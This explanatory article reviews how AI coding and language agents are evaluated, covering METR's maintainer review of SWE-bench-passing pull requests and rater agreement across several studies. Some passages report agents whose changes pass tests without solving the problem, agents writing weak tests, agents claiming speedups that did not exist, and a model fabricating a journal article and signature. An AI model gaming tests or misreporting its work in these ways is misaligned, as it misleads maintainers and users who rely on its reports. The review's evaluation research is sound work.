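In the second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four actual maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) by agents and 47 of the original human-written ones, from 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

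The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. METR doesn't rule out that they could guess. The human-written changes had been part of the projects for some time, so a maintainer might recognise one, and AI-written code often has a recognisable style.

Unlike in a normal review, the maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. They also had to ignore whether a change came with adequate tests of its own, which favoured the agents, since 14 of the 15 changes in the earlier study had lacked them. Agents often write weak tests in real projects too. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by coding agents and found that 80 per cent contained weak or no explicit checks of the result.

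The agents' changes included 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 appear to be failed changes that the maintainers reviewed to see whether the tests were too strict. They covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid solution to only one. METR therefore counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. That is reasonable, though the true error rate could be higher, because the 27 problems are a small sample and were not chosen at random.

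### The human-written changes as a baseline

Maintainers had merged all 47 human-written changes into these projects, yet the maintainers in the study accepted only 68 per cent of them. An agent that wrote code as good as the original would therefore score only about 68 per cent. To correct for this, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68.

Before the correction, the agents' average pass rate on the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. The underlying averages follow from these two figures. With $A$ for the share of problems on which an agent passed the tests and $M$ for the share on which maintainers accepted its change,

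$$A - M = 34.9, \qquad A - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2,$$

which gives an $M$ of about 23 and an $A$ of about 58.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, relative to the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written changes | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Agents, average of five models | 58% | 23% | 33% |

Before adjusting for the human baseline, the maintainers seem to reject 60 per cent of the agents' changes that pass the tests. But they also rejected 32 per cent of the human-written changes, all of which pass the tests. Relative to the human-written changes, the agents' shortfall is about 42 per cent, which METR rounds to "roughly half". The baseline therefore accounts for nearly a third of the original gap.

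The published margins of error don't account for uncertainty in the baseline. With 32 acceptances out of 47, the true baseline rate could plausibly be between 54 and 80 per cent, which would still leave a corrected gap of about 15 to 29 points.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers reject good work by agents as often as good work by people. If they recognised some of the human-written changes and accepted them with less scrutiny, 68 per cent is too high and the true gap is smaller. The gap could also be larger, because the human-written changes came from a random half of all the problems, whereas the agents' changes came mostly from problems that agents could solve. Those problems are probably easier, and maintainers may accept simple fixes more readily whoever writes them. If so, a baseline limited to those problems would be higher than 68 per cent.

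Most of the rejected human-written changes seem to have been close to acceptable. The maintainers estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge, and the human-written ones averaged 90 per cent. About 85 per cent of them scored at least 80 per cent. If a score of 80 per cent counts as a pass, the uncorrected gap between tests and maintainers falls to 23.8 points. METR calls the results with this criterion very similar to the main ones, but correcting for the 85 per cent pass rate of human-written changes leaves a gap of only about 18 points.

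Usually only one maintainer reviewed each change, so the study reports no kappa or other measure of agreement between reviewers. The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, the results can't distinguish higher standards at pytest from a stricter reviewer.

### Why maintainers rejected changes that passed

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, which could be that the change didn't solve the problem, that it broke other code, or that the code's quality was too low, for example because it ignored the project's conventions. METR charts the share of rejections for each reason but doesn't print the numbers. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The tests therefore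 didn't fully measure even whether the code worked.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its change passed without solving the problem. Maintainers accepted few additional changes from Claude Opus 4, although many changes that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

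The acceptance rates hide some of this progress, since a developer would much rather tidy up working code than debug code that doesn't work.

### The gap with newer agents

The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates did not close from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, and it may have grown. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates after correction for the human baseline (standard error 5.5), and 15.5 points a year faster without the correction. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with a shrinking gap.

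The post *Are LLMs not getting better?* makes a much bolder claim from the same data, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its author found that a constant acceptance rate fitted the results better than a gentle rise, but five models are too few to establish the claim. One reply to the post attributes part of the flat trend to the choice of models, which did not always include each company's strongest. The claim also does not account for the shift from broken code to untidy code.

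METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, on which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. This probably overstates the gap, because the calculation doesn't seem to adjust for the human baseline. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes, so a 50 per cent threshold is demanding.

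METR's *Notes*, a list of the organisation's shorter studies, contains no repeat with later models. The closest substitute is a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 maintainers wrote criteria for 150 tasks in their own projects. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet to get any points. Tests, other scripts and a language model check each change.

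Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 per cent on the full set and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent on those 50. These scores can't be used to extend METR's trend, because the tasks are different and the score also includes points for criteria that wouldn't block a merge. But they suggest that meeting maintainers' standards was still difficult for agents in June 2026.

These standards can be fine-grained. One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker. Lu and colleagues don't report whether a second maintainer of the same project would have done so.

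### Agreement on eleven aspects of quality

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) measured agreement separately for each aspect of quality. They built 129 tasks from recordings of real users' sessions with coding agents, so the products range from scripts to complete web applications. To choose the criteria, they read people's written reasons for preferring one product to another. Whether functionality was missing or complete came up in 58.5 per cent of these reasons, and the effort of repairs in 4.6 per cent. They chose 11 criteria, which experts weighted by importance to users.

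Two annotators with at least two years' experience in software development independently gave 56 products 0, 1 or 2 points on each dimension. Shi and colleagues compared the grades and the reasons, revised the descriptions of the grades, and had the annotators repeat the grading until they considered agreement high. A third annotator then reviewed each product and both sets of grades and reasons, and assigned the final reference grade.

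The table shows the kappas between the two annotators and the average kappa between an automated judge and each of them. The judge graded every product three times, and its final grade is the rounded mean of the three.

| Dimension | Evidence | Weight | Two people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Running the product | 20.0% | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Interface and interaction | Running the product | 7.5% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
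| Use of time and memory | Source code | 5.0% | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Presentation of information | Running the product | 5.0% | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Architecture and choice of technology | Source code | 7.5% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Authenticity of data | Running the product | 7.5% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Implementation of requirements | Source code | 22.5% | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Useful extra features | Source code | 2.5% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
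| Cost of repairs | Source code | 5.0% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Robustness | Source code | 10.0% | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Readability | Source code | 7.5% | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The annotators agreed most about whether the code runs, which is the most concrete question on the list, and least about readability, robustness and the cost of repairs, which all require a guess about how the code will fare later. Concreteness explains only part of the pattern, because they agreed less about whether a product implements the user's requirements, a fairly factual-sounding question, than about the interface. Agreement seems to depend more on whether they could see the product working. The four dimensions that involve running the product have an average kappa of 0.46, compared with 0.22 for the seven that people judge from the source code.

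With 56 products, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so the order in the middle of the table is unreliable. The kappa of 0 for readability may partly reflect how little the products differed, since kappa is exactly 0 when one annotator gives every product the same grade. Both annotators stayed within one point of the reference on readability for every product.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the automated judge can partly replace people, because it agreed with the reference on whether a product was at all usable 93.0 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for the annotators. This measure counts only whether a grade was above zero, so much of the agreement may be due to chance, as with the Remote Labor Index's 94.4 per cent. On the full scale, the judge's weighted kappa with people was 0.14, less than half of the 0.34 between the annotators. The judge came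 close to the annotators' level of agreement only on architecture.

Comparisons with the reference grades are harder to interpret, because the third annotator had seen the other two annotators' grades. Those two have an average kappa with the reference as high as 0.54 partly because their opinions influenced it. On extra features, however, the third annotator overruled them and gave grades that averaged 0.7 points higher on the two-point scale. The judge matched the reference slightly better than the two annotators did on these features, with a kappa of 0.14 against 0.12, and Shi and colleagues count this as an advantage for the judge. But the two annotators agreed with each other much better than the judge agreed with either of them.

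The judge's results may even overstate its accuracy. Shi and colleagues revised its instructions over several rounds to match the reference grades, and they do not report testing the final version on a separate set of products.

If maintainers resemble these annotators, their rejections for poor code quality are less repeatable than their rejections for broken functions. But maintainers may well agree with each other more than the annotators did, since people who maintain the same project share its conventions and have argued about them before.

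### First drafts and finished work

METR uses the gap to argue that taking test scores at face value overstates how useful agents are. Somebody who sees a score of 60 per cent may assume that the agent can resolve 60 per cent of real problems, but maintainers would accept far fewer of its solutions without changes. This may help to explain why METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, although the best models could already complete 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. A developer who spends 26 minutes repairing a change that passes its tests loses much of the time the agent saved.

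The main reply is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually get comments from a reviewer and revise their work. The human-written changes in the study were the versions that maintainers eventually merged, so the study compares the agents' first drafts with finished work. METR accepts this and does not claim that agents cannot pass review. It expects that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. A fairer comparison would include people's first drafts, or let the agents respond to the maintainers' comments.

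In *Trace2Eval*, agents that received a list of the weaknesses in their products and tried again raised their scores by an average of 10 points out of 100, more than when they repeated the task without feedback. The scores came from the automated judge, which agrees poorly with people, so part of the gain may not reflect improvements that people would recognise. But some of the repairs were clearly real. One agent replaced a placeholder for a web application's interface with working pages and forms. Revision also made some products worse. Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, improved 71 of its 129 products and made 34 worse.

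Feedback also takes reviewers' time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. An agent whose change is eventually accepted may still have required more work from maintainers than a human contributor would have.

The other reply is that maintainers vary. The baseline corrects for their average strictness towards finished human work, but it doesn't explain why they rejected 15 changes that had already been accepted. They may have disagreed with their predecessors, applied newer standards, or been more cautious because they couldn't run the usual checks. Having two maintainers review the same changes would separate disagreement between maintainers from the other two explanations. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that existing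 research offers little insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes, including how much evidence they want before they trust one.

Standards also differ between projects. METR points out that large, mature projects need strict rules on documentation and formatting, while much other software doesn't. An agent's change that the stdlib-js maintainers would reject might be good enough for a script that only one person uses.

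Many decisions in real projects involve little human judgement, so they are not necessarily a better source than a staged review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents proposed to popular projects. Only about 13,000 had any recorded review, and agents were the only reviewers for 59 per cent of those. Some maintainers will have read a change without leaving a comment, but there is no way to count how many did.

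Even a real merge doesn't prove that the code does what it should. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which agents claimed to have made a program faster. Nine of them produced no significant speedup or made the program slower, which the maintainers could have found out by timing it before and after the change.

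## Agreement criterion by criterion among raters of language agents

The annotators who graded products by coding agents agreed much better about whether code runs than about whether it is readable, which suggests that agreement falls as criteria become more qualitative. Studies of language agents, which give advice, counsel clients or operate other software, support this only in part. Raters seem to disagree most about tone and consistency of style, but they agreed well on one criterion that is just as qualitative. The material they rated also affected their agreement, even when the question stayed the same.

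### Eight criteria for answers written in a role

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how telling a language model to answer in a role, or persona, such as a doctor or a security engineer, changes its answer. They took real requests that contained a role, made a second version of each without it, and had eight models respond to both versions in short conversations with a simulated user. For each criterion, an automated judge answered three to seven yes-or-no questions that a model had written for that task, and the share of passes was converted to a score from 1 to 5.

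To check the judge, three annotators answered the same questions about 100 pairs of responses without knowing which response had the persona. The kappa between annotators was 0.619 for all criteria together. For the separate criteria, Ji and colleagues publish the kappa between each annotator and the automated judge:

| Criterion | What the questions ask | Kappa of each annotator with the judge |
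|---|---|---|
| Persona embodiment | Does the answer reflect the perspective and experience of the assigned role? | 0.83, 0.77, 0.77 |
| Expert depth | Does it weigh priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases as an expert would? | 0.76, 0.78, 0.76 |
| Procedural fidelity | Is the plan, table or code complete and usable? | 0.73, 0.73, 0.78 |
| Domain correctness | Are the facts, rules and calculations right? | 0.69, 0.73, 0.80 |
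| Non-fabrication | Does the conversation support details such as citations and statistics? | 0.59, 0.49, 0.63 |
| Task consistency | Do later turns keep to earlier decisions? | 0.55, 0.43, 0.57 |
| Register and genre | Do the tone, genre and amount of jargon suit the task and the audience? | 0.36, 0.38, 0.54 |
| Style consistency | Does the voice stay the same throughout the conversation? | 0.51, 0.06, 0.25 |

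Because raters agreed little on register and style consistency, Ji and colleagues report those scores only descriptively and base no quantitative claims on them. For non-fabrication and task consistency, they interpret the direction of a difference but not its size. They use exact figures for expert depth and procedural fidelity.

They also write that the annotators agreed poorly with each other on register and style consistency, though they give no figures. The table supports this for style consistency, where two annotators had kappas of 0.51 and 0.06 with the judge. If they had given the same answers, their kappas would be the same, so they must have disagreed with each other.

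Kappa can also be low because failures are rare, and the models scored high on register and style consistency, at roughly 76 to 93 out of 100. Their scores for persona embodiment were lower and more varied, at 47 to 80. But rare failures can't be the whole explanation, because one model failed on non-fabrication in only 7.3 per cent of its responses with a persona, and agreement on that criterion was still clearly better than on style consistency.

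Ji and colleagues suggest that raters agreed so well on persona embodiment because the persona gives them something definite to compare the answer with. A rater can look for things that a cardiologist would notice, but has to decide alone which tone suits a given audience. By the same reasoning, raters might agree more about whether a Minecraft house matches its village than about whether it looks good, because they can compare the house with the village. A study could test this by asking raters both questions about the same houses.

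A criterion that sounds factual can also lack a clear standard. The annotators judged non-fabrication by deciding whether the conversation supported a detail, without looking anything up, and they applied different thresholds. In one request in the study, a user wanted a long medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. The model that answered as a medical researcher made up X-ray measurements and, in later turns, a journal article and a doctor's signature. The article is plainly a fabrication, but one rater could accept the X-ray measurements as part of the requested case study and another could count them against the model.

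The checklists probably raised agreement on all eight criteria. They specified what to look for, so annotators didn't have to decide which requirements mattered or how much each should count.

### Counselling dialogues and branching structures

In *PsychAgent*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two graduate students with psychology-related training rate 522 dialogues by three AI counsellors, including their own. The students and a language model, Gemini-3, gave marks from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The agreement figures are quadratic weighted kappas, which weight a difference of two marks four times as heavily as a difference of one.

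| Criterion | What the raters assess | The two students | Gemini-3 with each student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether the help suits the client's problem and is clear and feasible | 0.75 | 0.81, 0.91 |
| Ethics | Whether the counsellor responds safely and respects boundaries | 0.61 | 0.76, 0.82 |
| Interaction | Whether the conversation is coherent and natural | 0.58 | 0.69, 0.84 |
| Perception | Whether the counsellor understands the client's emotions and shows empathy | 0.55 | 0.66, 0.84 |

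All four criteria are qualitative, but the students agreed noticeably more on intervention than on the other three. Raters can point to advice in the text, whereas their judgement of empathy depends more on how a sentence comes across. However, Yang and colleagues point out that the marks for perception were bunched at the top of the scale, leaving little variation for the raters to agree about. The 522 dialogues also come from only 25 cases, so the small gap in agreement between interaction and perception could easily be due to chance.

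The students' agreement varied almost as much by counsellor as by criterion. Across counsellors, it ranged from 0.53 for dialogues by TheraMind, an earlier counselling agent, to 0.70 for those by the general-purpose model Qwen3-Max.

*TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because its raters answered the same question about two kinds of object. Its agents adjust the settings of a program that calculates where a structure needs material. A designer asked for tree-like branching, and the agents revised each design four times. Four people then rated 50 phone stands and 50 beams from 1 to 5 for branching and visual complexity. Kappas between pairs of raters ranged from 0.24 to 0.58 for the phone stands but only from 0.22 to 0.32 for the beams, which Stewart and colleagues consider inherently harder to judge.

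A kappa therefore depends on the material rated as well as the question, so it may not hold for new material. The instructions may also have lowered agreement in this study. Raters had to compare designs only within each sequence of five, so each rater could set a new standard for every sequence.

### Crowd workers on support for human agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested whether AI assistants support people's ability to shape their own future. They tested six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and keeping social boundaries when a user proposes a friendship. OpenAI's model o3 scored each response, starting from 10 points and deducting points for specific faults. For example, it deducted 8 points for making an important decision for the user, and 2 for failing to mention that the decision is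 important.

For comparison, 468 crowd workers assessed 900 of the responses, with about five assessments per response. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others, and 0.583 between o3 and the workers' average.

An alpha of 0.320 is low, and two individual workers would agree even less, because averaging the others' scores removes some of the noise in them. If the workers differed only through independent noise, the alpha between two of them would be about 0.2.

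Sturgeon and colleagues report agreement between pairs of models for each behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had an alpha of 0.927 on leaving important decisions to the user and 0.627 on encouraging learning. The decisions score depends mainly on whether the assistant chose for the user, which is fairly easy to see. To score encouragement of learning, a rater must also consider whether a method leaves the student anything to work out and whether the explanation suits the student's level.

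This fits the idea that interpretation reduces agreement, but the evidence comes from two models, which may not find the same things difficult as people do. The assistants' average scores also varied more on decisions (2 to 81 per cent) than on learning (9 to 62 per cent), and alpha tends to be higher when the rated items differ more.

### Which figures can be compared

| Study | Raters and material | Scale | Statistic | Between people | Model with people |
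|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 3 annotators, 100 pairs of responses | Yes or no | Kappa | 0.62 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | 468 crowd workers, 900 responses | Score per response | Alpha with an average | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 graduate students, 522 dialogues | 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0.77 and 0.88 |
| Stewart and colleagues, phone stands | 4 raters, 50 designs | 1 to 5 | Kappa | 0.24 to 0.58 | 0.12 to 0.16 |
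| Stewart and colleagues, beams | 4 raters, 50 designs | 1 to 5 | Kappa | 0.22 to 0.32 | −0.11 to 0.02 |

The figures for agreement between people can't be used to rank the studies, because the students' kappa is weighted and the one for the designs apparently isn't. This may be part of why people seem to agree much better about counselling than about branching, since weighting can raise kappa a lot. If two raters give the same mark to half of 100 designs and marks one step apart to the other half, with the marks spread fairly evenly over the scale, their ordinary kappa is about 0.37 and their quadratic weighted kappa about 0.86. The raters of the phone stands had a roughly similar pattern, with identical marks in 40 to 66 per cent of cases and marks at most one step apart in 84 to 96 per cent.

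The 0.32 for crowd workers compares one person with an average, whereas the other figures compare individuals.

The 0.62 and 0.68 also combine several criteria, which can make agreement look higher, as may have happened with the first Minecraft settlement jury. Yang and colleagues' combined figure is 0.675, while their four separate kappas average 0.62.

Comparisons within a row are much safer, because the model and the people assessed the same material and the statistic is the same. Readers can also compare criteria within one study, with some caution when the marks for one criterion fall in a narrow range.

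### Why a model can match the average rater better than a person does

In the studies of counselling and human agency, the model agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. In the persona study, the two levels of agreement were about equal. This can happen because a person's score reflects what raters have in common, but also that person's habits, mood and lapses of attention. When researchers compare two people, both people's quirks lower the agreement. A model's scores can be much steadier. When Sturgeon and colleagues reworded the introduction to the scoring rules or reordered the possible faults, o3's scores hardly changed, with alphas of about 0.9.

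An invented example shows how much this matters, and why a high figure doesn't make the model right. Suppose that each rater's score is the sum of three unrelated parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{length} + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose each score is the sum of three independent parts: quality, which the raters should measure; length, a preference for long answers that all the raters share; and noise, which differs for each rater. If their variances are 1, 1 and 6, the correlation between two raters is 0.25. Averaging four raters reduces the noise variance from 6 to 1.5, so the average has a variance of 3.5. The table compares this average with a fifth rater and with three models that have no noise.

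| | Correlation with the average of four raters | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth rater | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| A model that measures quality and length | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| A model that measures only quality | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| A model that measures only length | 0.53 | 0.00 |

All three models correlate with the average better than the fifth rater does. The model that measures only length does exactly as well as the one that measures quality perfectly, and the model that shares the raters' bias towards length does better than both. Hiring more raters would widen its lead. With a very large number of raters, it would correlate perfectly with their average, while the perfect measure of quality would reach only 0.71.

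Length may have inflated some of these scores. Responses with a persona were longer, and for the Qwen models Ji and colleagues found that the persona raised expert depth by 0.97 points on the five-point scale, or 0.36 after adjusting for length. The rest of the gain isn't necessarily a mistake, since a longer answer can contain more expertise. Agreement between the judge and the annotators can't show whether it is, because they may all give longer answers higher scores for length alone.

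In the counselling data, Gemini-3 had kappas of 0.770 and 0.877 with the two students. Their product is 0.675, which equals the kappa between the students. The same calculation comes within 0.02 of the students' agreement on each of the four criteria. If these kappas behave like correlations, the model captured everything the students' marks had in common and added almost no noise.

However, the students and the model had the same instructions, which told them, for example, to give a 3 when the evidence was limited and to use 5 sparingly. Sharing instructions pushes raters towards similar marks, whether or not the instructions describe good counselling. Yang and colleagues sensibly treat Gemini-3 as an additional rater whose style is closer to one student's than the other's, and don't claim that it is the correct standard.

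In *HumanAgencyBench*, a model that exactly reproduced the crowd workers' shared opinion would have an alpha of roughly 0.75 with their average, if the workers' noise is independent. o3's alpha was 0.583, so it departed from that opinion to some extent, and either side could be wrong. When Sturgeon and colleagues reviewed disagreements, they tended to side with the model, and they suspect that the workers lacked time or knowledge of the subject. But they also wrote the scoring rules, so they were checking whether a score fitted their own definition of support for agency. A worker who disagreed with the model may have understood the response but seen no harm in a friendship with an AI.

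### Good agreement and different conclusions

Raters can agree well on individual items and still disagree about how much better one agent is than another. The two students and Gemini-3 all rated Qwen3-Max above TheraMind, but its lead was 0.20 points in one student's marks, 0.38 in the other's and 0.47 in Gemini-3's. Someone relying on Gemini-3 alone would see a lead more than twice as large as the first student's marks gave.

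For small differences, even the direction can depend on the judge. The annotators in the persona study had kappas of about 0.7 to 0.8 with the automated judge on domain correctness, which seems good enough to trust. Ji and colleagues then had four models score the same 200 pairs with the same checklists:

| Judge | Effect of the persona on domain correctness | Effect on task consistency | Effect on procedural fidelity |
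|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.02 | +0.12 | +0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.07 | −0.45 | +0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.15 | −0.40 | +0.52 |

All four judges scored answers with personas about half a point higher for completeness and usability. They disagreed about whether personas made answers more correct, so Ji and colleagues report that result as specific to their main judge. If they had used only one judge and validated it on the same annotators, they would have had no reason to doubt the result.

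The persona study also includes a quantitative criterion that needs no rater. A program checked whether responses obeyed explicit rules, such as a ban on certain words or a fixed number of sentences, and all eight models did 17 to 30 percentage points worse with a persona. One user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text, with no commas in the response. Without a persona, the model returned only the pattern and passed. With an analyst persona, it added an explanation containing four commas and failed. Although the response clearly broke the rule, people can disagree about whether the explanation made it more useful.

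The automated judge in *TO-Agents* had the opposite problem. It agreed poorly with people about individual designs, but its average scores were close to theirs. For the beams, the judge averaged 3.00 and the people 2.97, and Stewart and colleagues conclude that agreement was strong at the aggregate level. This conclusion is too generous, because the judge gave 89 per cent of its scores between 2 and 4. Its average was therefore almost bound to be near the middle of the scale, where the people's average also happened to be.

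People thought the beams improved as the agents revised them, but the judge's average score for each revision began at 3.3 and ended slightly lower. The agents are told to base each revision on the design the judge scored highest, so if the judge misses an improvement, they can end up revising a worse beam.

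## Why raters disagree and how the disagreement is handled

Two raters who disagree about a Minecraft house may have different tastes, or one of them may have missed the hole that the agent made in a neighbour's wall. Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, could be 0.3 in either case. Pointing out the hole would resolve the disagreement only if one of them had missed it.

Researchers classify the causes of disagreement in several ways. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers, distinguishes error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the rater. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups them by whether they lie in the material, the task or the rater, and notes that they can interact. For ratings of agents, it helps to separate six causes, because each needs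 a different remedy.

| Cause | Typical pattern in the answers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | One rater departs from the others even on obvious cases, or gives the same answer every time | Screening |
| Missed evidence | Raters split on a factual question about particular recordings, and agree once they see the relevant moment | Better viewing tools |
| Unclear criteria | Raters split on a whole class of cases, and their explanations answer different questions | Clearer questions |
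| Different weights | Raters agree on each criterion but not on the overall judgement | Stated weights |
| Different tastes | The same raters take the same sides repeatedly, even after discussion | Reporting the distribution |
| Agents too similar | Raters often contradict their own earlier answers, and the votes are almost even | More episodes |

### Telling the causes apart

The best way to catch careless raters is to include cases with an obvious answer. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in automated judges, researchers altered some language models' answers so that they deserved low scores on a particular dimension. They removed raters who repeatedly failed to notice, and had others redo the work. Milani and colleagues report that BASALT's organisers excluded workers who, for example, gave the same answer to every task. Removing raters merely because they disagree with the majority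 is riskier, because it also removes careful people with unusual tastes and makes people seem to agree more than they do.

When raters miss evidence, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater. Suppose an agent breaks a wall and each of five raters has a 40 per cent chance of noticing. A majority will report the damage only 32 per cent of the time, although there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one rater saw it. The organisers would do better to ask raters when the damage happened and then check that moment in the video. A map of every block the agent changed would help even more.

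*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an unclear task. A user tells a language model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server's strengths, and the other prints a command prompt and waits. Raters who prefer different answers may have read the request differently. If they still disagree after the researchers clarify it, they more likely differ in taste or in how much weight they give to different qualities of an answer.

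When faults have fixed deductions, like those of Sturgeon and colleagues, raters who find the same faults must give the same score. Raters may still think the deductions are wrong, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users would prefer assistants that score lower.

Raters can split 60 to 40 either because their tastes differ or because the agents are similar. The repeat viewings suggested for BASALT would help to distinguish the two causes. If the raters have firm preferences, nearly all of them will give the same answer again. If the houses are so similar that each rater has a 60 per cent chance of picking the first one on each viewing, only 52 per cent will repeat their answer.

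More episodes help distinguish agents of similar ability, because a small difference shows only over many attempts. If one agent builds the better house in 55 per cent of worlds, it takes about 400 worlds for its expected lead to exceed the margin of error.

### A benchmark with several causes at once

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which language models summarise the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated, from 1 to 5, the emojis that eight models chose for 290 sentences. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014, so the raters' agreement was barely better than chance.

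The three raters differed in strictness, with average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. As with the settlement juries, this alone doesn't affect the ranking. They also differed in how much they liked long answers and emoji. For each additional emoji, one rater gave an extra third of a point and another gave less than a tenth of a point, while the third showed no clear preference. The best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart, so these preferences could easily decide the ranking.

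Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when one rater was excluded and last when another was. According to the abstract, the winner changes whichever rater is excluded, but in the detailed results Gemma-3-27B stays first in one of the three cases. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only answers with equal numbers of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth to first.

The usual statistical test found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. That test checks whether the same three people would prefer the same model on new sentences. A test of whether new raters would prefer the same model found no significant differences. Anyone choosing a model for the public needs to know whether new raters would share the preference.

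### What averaging can do

If raters differ through independent noise, averaging their scores works well. Suppose the correlation between two raters is 0.3, so 30 per cent of the variance in a rater's scores reflects something that all raters share and 70 per cent is individual. With five raters, the individual part of the average falls to a fifth, or 14, while the shared part stays at 30. The reliability of the average is therefore 30/44, or 0.68. This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which also gives the rise from 0.40 to 0.77 mentioned at the beginning. For $k$ raters with a single-rater reliability of $r$,

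$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

| Raters | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The first few raters help most, and going from 0.81 to 0.90 takes 11 more raters. Two individual raters still correlate at only 0.3, no matter how many raters are averaged.

The formula only works if the models really differ in quality. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that their ranking had a reliability of 0.34 and that 27 raters would raise it to 0.8. This seems to treat all the observed differences between the models' averages as real. But if all eight models were equally good, three raters with such different preferences would typically produce even larger differences than those observed. Adding raters would then bring the averages closer together, and the ranking would never become reliable.

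### What averaging cannot do

Now suppose that 60 per cent of people firmly prefer a plain house and 40 per cent a decorated one. A majority of 101 raters will choose the plain house about 98 per cent of the time, so the ranking is very stable. But two people picked at random agree only 52 per cent of the time, and if everyone is given the plain house, 40 per cent of users get the one they like less. If those who prefer the plain house give it 5 out of 5 and the others give it 1, the average is 3.4, which matches nobody's opinion.

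*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports a similar limit in simulations of people marking objects in images. Agreement scores rose as raters were added, but improved little beyond about six to eight raters. When the raters belonged to two sizeable groups with different conventions, agreement stayed noticeably lower even with more raters.

A single score also hides any circle of preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such a circle can arise even if three raters agree completely about how well each agent did on each criterion, as in this invented example:

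| | Style | Completeness | Care for the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One rater cares mainly about style and ranks the agents A, B, C. A second cares about completeness and ranks them B, C, A. A third cares about the village and ranks them C, A, B. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

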